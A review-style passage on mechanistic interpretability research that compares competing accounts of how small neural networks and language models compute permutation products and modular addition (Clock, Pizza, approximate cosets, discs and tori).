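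The new program also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the proposed circuit in one of two ways. In some, the vector a differed between neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues found for integrals in modular addition. The 55 networks without either departure had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Departures were more common for the even permutations of five objects, occurring in 78% of networks.

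Wu and colleagues object that the matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. It identifies the representation that a neuron uses but not the particular combination of matrix entries, which determines how the circuit works. They also object that the coset account leaves too much open, because many choices of levels cancel in the right cases and some of them would produce a poor network. The coset account also gives little detail about the output weights and omits the bias, a constant that the output layer adds to each score.

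They also showed that the causal tests were less decisive than they had seemed, by repeating the tests on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply. Yet every test changed performance in the same direction as before. For example, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. This is because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and in the proposed circuit the contributions of the plain x cancel across neurons. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate.

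The failed guarantee does not refute the coset account either. Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions wherever the account left details unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these may have been too pessimistic.

### Different networks or different explanations?

The dispute over S5 is mainly about how to describe a given network. The three studies largely agree that networks with different seeds use different representations or different subgroups. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had some neurons for the sign and some for the position of a single object, but many also used other subgroups. The networks therefore do not converge on the same features. It is less certain whether they converge on the same circuit, because the 45 networks that Wu and colleagues could not fully explain may run a variant of it or something else.

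On S5, the matrix and coset accounts are partly compatible, since the neurons have the properties that both teams reported. The accounts still disagree about the intermediate quantities, because only the matrix account requires the network to compute the product ρ(ab). It can be hard to agree on a description of even a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained one to report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

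### Two mechanisms in language models

The evidence of a real difference between networks is stronger when the task involves a long sequence of permutations. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the running product after each step. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and for S5, used 90% of them for training, and trained for 20 epochs. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained and others with random initial weights.

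Each model learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of permutations, so block length doubles with each layer. Seven doublings are enough for 100 permutations. In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute whether the whole product is even or odd, which requires only counting the odd permutations. The model then finds the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

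Li and colleagues distinguished the two algorithms by overwriting parts of the models' internal activity and by training simple classifiers to read the product or its parity from each layer. They found attention heads that attend more to odd permutations, but only in the models with the parity mechanism. In one such model for S3, the clearest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model for S3, the highest figure was 3.3%. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either algorithm should pass the tests for it, but that passing them doesn't prove the model uses that algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

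The associative models generally performed better on sequences longer than those in training. Two runs could end with different mechanisms even when only the order of the training data differed. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity mechanism if not, and their size had little effect. Training first on parity alone reliably produced the parity mechanism, even in pretrained Pythia models.

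Only some of these models compute the parity separately before the full product, so their intermediate quantities differ. On S3, all the models with this parity mechanism arranged the six possible products as a triangular prism, with the even permutations on one face and the odd ones on the other, but which even permutation was paired with which odd one varied from model to model.

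## The case for one common algorithm, and how far it extends (2025–2026)

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. This claim is about the network's overall procedure. In the geometry and topology study mentioned earlier, Moisescu-Pareja and largely the same team made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also compute the same intermediate quantities.

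### From remainders to approximate cosets

The proposed algorithm is a looser version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives conditions for recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose c is between 0 and 90 and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. (The main text of the preprint misprints the 13 as 3.) The first remainder narrows c to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Any pair of remainders fits exactly one number in this range, because 7 and 13 share no factor and their product is 91. Each list is a coset, so recovering the number means intersecting cosets.

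A network could add modulo 91 this way by working out the sum modulo 7 and modulo 13, then choosing the candidate that fits both. McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to do this when the modulus has several factors. But their networks often learned only one frequency that matched an exact coset, alongside others that did not, and the neurons behaved alike for both kinds of frequency. Because of this, and because a prime modulus has no such cosets, they loosened the definition.

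Their account starts from what they call a simple neuron, whose input is the sum of a sinusoid in a and a sinusoid in b with the same frequency. With w = 2πk/p as before, its input is cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−t)), and its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(w(c−s−t)). The neuron responds most strongly when a = s and b = t, and its output weight is largest for c = s + t, the right answer for that pair.

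A neuron like this also responds to other numbers near s on its circle. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues called Model A, for example, the modulus is 59 and one of the frequencies is 15. At that frequency, adding 4 to a number turns its point by 60/59 of a circle, almost back to where it started. The nearest neighbours of 20 on this circle are therefore 16 and 24, followed by 12 and 28. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbours. In general, when k and p share no factor, the run moves in steps of d, where kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by p.

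Exact cosets are a special case. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point, so the 66 numbers occupy only six positions. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, numbers that differ by 6 land close together but not on the same point.

The common algorithm then has three steps:

1. The network learns a small number of frequencies.
2. For each frequency, a group of simple neurons with different values of s and t covers the circle. Together they give candidate c a score close to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is high for the whole approximate coset around the right answer.
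3. The output layer adds the scores. Only the right answer is at the top on every circle.

If the right answer is 20, candidates 16 and 24 score 0.99 at frequency 15 but only 0.57 at frequency 17, which Model A also uses. Candidates 13 and 27 score 0.99 at frequency 17 but 0.19 at frequency 15. Adding the scores has the same effect as intersecting the cosets.

McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It doesn't specify how the neurons produce the score in step 2, and the Clock and the Pizza do this differently. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures without changing the algorithm.

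### Why a handful of frequencies is enough

With m frequencies of equal strength, the right answer scores m. A wrong candidate comes close to m only if it lies near the right answer on almost every circle. If the frequencies are random, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are p − 1 wrong candidates, so m needs to grow only in proportion to log p to rule them all out.

McCracken and colleagues estimate that the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, when

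m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the estimate reduces to m > ln p, or about 4.7 for modulus 113. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies. The match is suggestive, but other choices of ρ and δ would give other numbers. The paper presents the estimate as a theorem, but the proof is heuristic because it replaces the cosine with an approximation that overstates how far the more distant candidates fall behind. The frequencies are also not quite random. At modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4.

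McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on moduli up to 4,999, and transformers with constant or learned attention on moduli up to 4,013. In all three designs, the number of frequencies grew slowly with the modulus, closely following a logarithmic curve.

A logarithmic number of frequencies is enough, but that doesn't explain why training stops there, since using every frequency would give the right answer a larger lead. When McCracken and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, it learned about p/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. They were the first to identify these triggers, but they say they do not know why the number drops. They also leave open the possibility that networks with few frequencies learn something different from networks with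 all of them, and that no one has noticed it yet. This is a sizeable gap in the case for universality, because adding a single layer is enough to cause the drop.

### How well the description fits

To test the simple-neuron model, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, using ten seeds at each setting. They then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. In large parts of the grid, all ten networks at each setting still answered every pair correctly.

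In networks without attention, separate waves in a and b were enough to fit the neurons in every layer. In transformers they fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. The first-layer result need not conflict with the second-degree polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons in a one-layer transformer. Those polynomials describe a neuron's activity after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of first-degree waves creates second-degree terms.

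The fit also improved with width. Weaker secondary waves like those Yip and colleagues found were rarer in wider networks. The comparison covered four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, with 500 networks of each design at each width.

The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. Among 5,000 networks trained with modulus 66, every design favoured frequencies with exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence that the networks try to imitate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But across 100,000 seeds at modulus 91 (7 × 13), every frequency appeared about equally often, as at the prime modulus 89. They call this strong evidence too, but for the claim that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus has factors. These results give little support to an account that fits both. They may differ because frequencies with very few positions need fewer neurons. At modulus 66,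 frequencies 22 and 33 place all the numbers on only three and two positions, and networks used far fewer neurons on them. At modulus 91, the smallest number of positions available is seven.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for agreement in the networks' intermediate quantities. They trained four designs on addition modulo 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, and two without attention, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that concatenates them. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group as a single shape, with one point for each pair (a, b).

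For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The pair (a, b) enters only through the two sums in brackets. These are the coordinates of twice the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the neurons instead carry four separate numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give a circle for a and a circle for b, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four designs follow the same route, from a torus or its projection to a circle that represents a + b.

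They also examined Model A and Model B, the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. For the frequency they plotted in each, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. The Clock's circle also needs only two dimensions, so the percentage alone would not distinguish the two algorithms, but the plots do, because the points filled a disc in both networks. The disc in Model B is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because that network had been the example of the Clock. In a network with concatenated embeddings, four components explained about 25% of the variance each, as a torus requires.

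For a larger comparison, they trained 703 networks of each design (2,812 in all). One sentence in the main text could mean 703 in total, but the appendices give 703 per design. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most, which lies on the line a = b when the phases match. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. They applied the same distance to the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to sort Clocks from Pizzas. The distance's scale depends on the data, so comparisons are safest within a column.

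| Designs compared | Phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
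| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

A further test counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in each shape. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. The test used 100 seeds for each model of one, two or three layers. The first layer mostly gave discs in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add embeddings, while the networks that concatenate embeddings gave tori. In later layers, circles replaced the discs, slightly sooner with learned attention than with constant attention.

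### Objections to the unification

The theorem about discs and tori assumes simple neurons, which add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. That sum can never equal a wave in *a* + *b*, so the assumption rules out the Clock's circle, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark. They answer that the assumption holds in practice. The discs in the released models support this claim, since finding principal components does not require assuming simple neurons. The phase comparison supports it less, because it records only where each neuron peaks and would miss an additional wave in *a* + *b*.

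An appendix reports such waves in networks with learned attention, where some first-layer neurons combine the simple form with a term in a + b of the same frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. This fits the finding of Nanda and colleagues that attention heads did only part of the multiplication. In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues accept that both algorithms leave traces in both designs. They place the Pizza's form in the first layer and the Clock's in later layers and the logits.

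The two attention designs are the closest pair in every column of the table, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress, but how close they are depends on the measure. The gap between them is about a third of the next smallest gap for phases, but 80% of it for gradient symmetricity. Gradient symmetricity measures how the logits respond to the embeddings, so it includes whatever attention contributes, while the phases describe only the neurons' preferred inputs. The most likely explanation is that the two designs share a main mechanism and learned attention adds something to it. The paper is also inconsistent about the networks that add embeddings. The main text describes them as nearly the same as both transformers, but an appendix describes the transformers as "far from vector addition", which is the operation that defines the Pizza.

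A broader worry is that any two correct procedures count as the same if the description is loose enough. McCracken and colleagues are open to this worry because they use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves (the computational level), how it solves it (the algorithmic level) and how it is physically built. In an appendix, they place their common algorithm at the computational level, where all networks that add correctly agree trivially. Their description is more specific than that, since it rules out a memorised table of sums and makes predictions about the shape of the neurons and the number of frequencies that experiments could have contradicted. But it doesn't cover the midpoint or the angle sum, so it cannot show that Clock and Pizza networks agree on those, and that part of the case depends on the discs.

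Treating the disc and the torus as one family raises the same problem. Projecting the torus onto the disc loses information, because every pair of opposite inputs lands at the centre of the disc, while the torus keeps those pairs apart. So networks with concatenated embeddings respond about equally to all pairs, while the other three designs respond most when a and b are close.

The theorem also assumes circular embeddings, which many of Zhong and colleagues' networks seemed to lack. McCracken and colleagues reply that the circles are there and that the plots paired principal components of different frequencies. They consider the puzzle solved, but they demonstrate their explanation in only one network of their own, trained with modulus 91.

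The waves in the weights can also differ in shape, with almost no effect on the general procedure. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons and no learned embedding on addition modulo 97. Across 15 seeds, the input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. A single sinusoid explains only 81% of the variance in a perfect square wave, so these are not quite simple neurons. They still follow the simple neuron's phase rule, in which the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, and each still responds most strongly to numbers that are close together on its circle. When Swaroop replaced all the weights with ideal waves, accuracy stayed above 99.9% whether the input waves were square or smooth.

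### Other groups and language models

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. For permutations, they rely on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete. In a newer test on dihedral groups, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found both exact and approximate cosets in networks without attention (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*). A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, extends the finding to transformers and again reports a logarithmic number of representations. Confirmation from an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

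Accounts of how language models do ordinary addition conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a Clock-like method. As *Close enough?* (2026) summarises their work, models place numbers on a helix and build the helix for a + b from those for a and b. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who attribute arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm.

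Both could be right about different models. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the representations that models learn when trained on addition from scratch depend on how numbers are split into tokens, the units of text a model processes. If a number spans several tokens, the model must compute a sum modulo 1,000 for each output token, and it learns circular representations. If each number is one token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights.

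A model with circular representations doesn't necessarily use the small networks' procedure either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, calculates with hours, days and months. The model first computes the ordinary sum in base 10, using waves, then converts it to a cycle of 24, 7 or 12.
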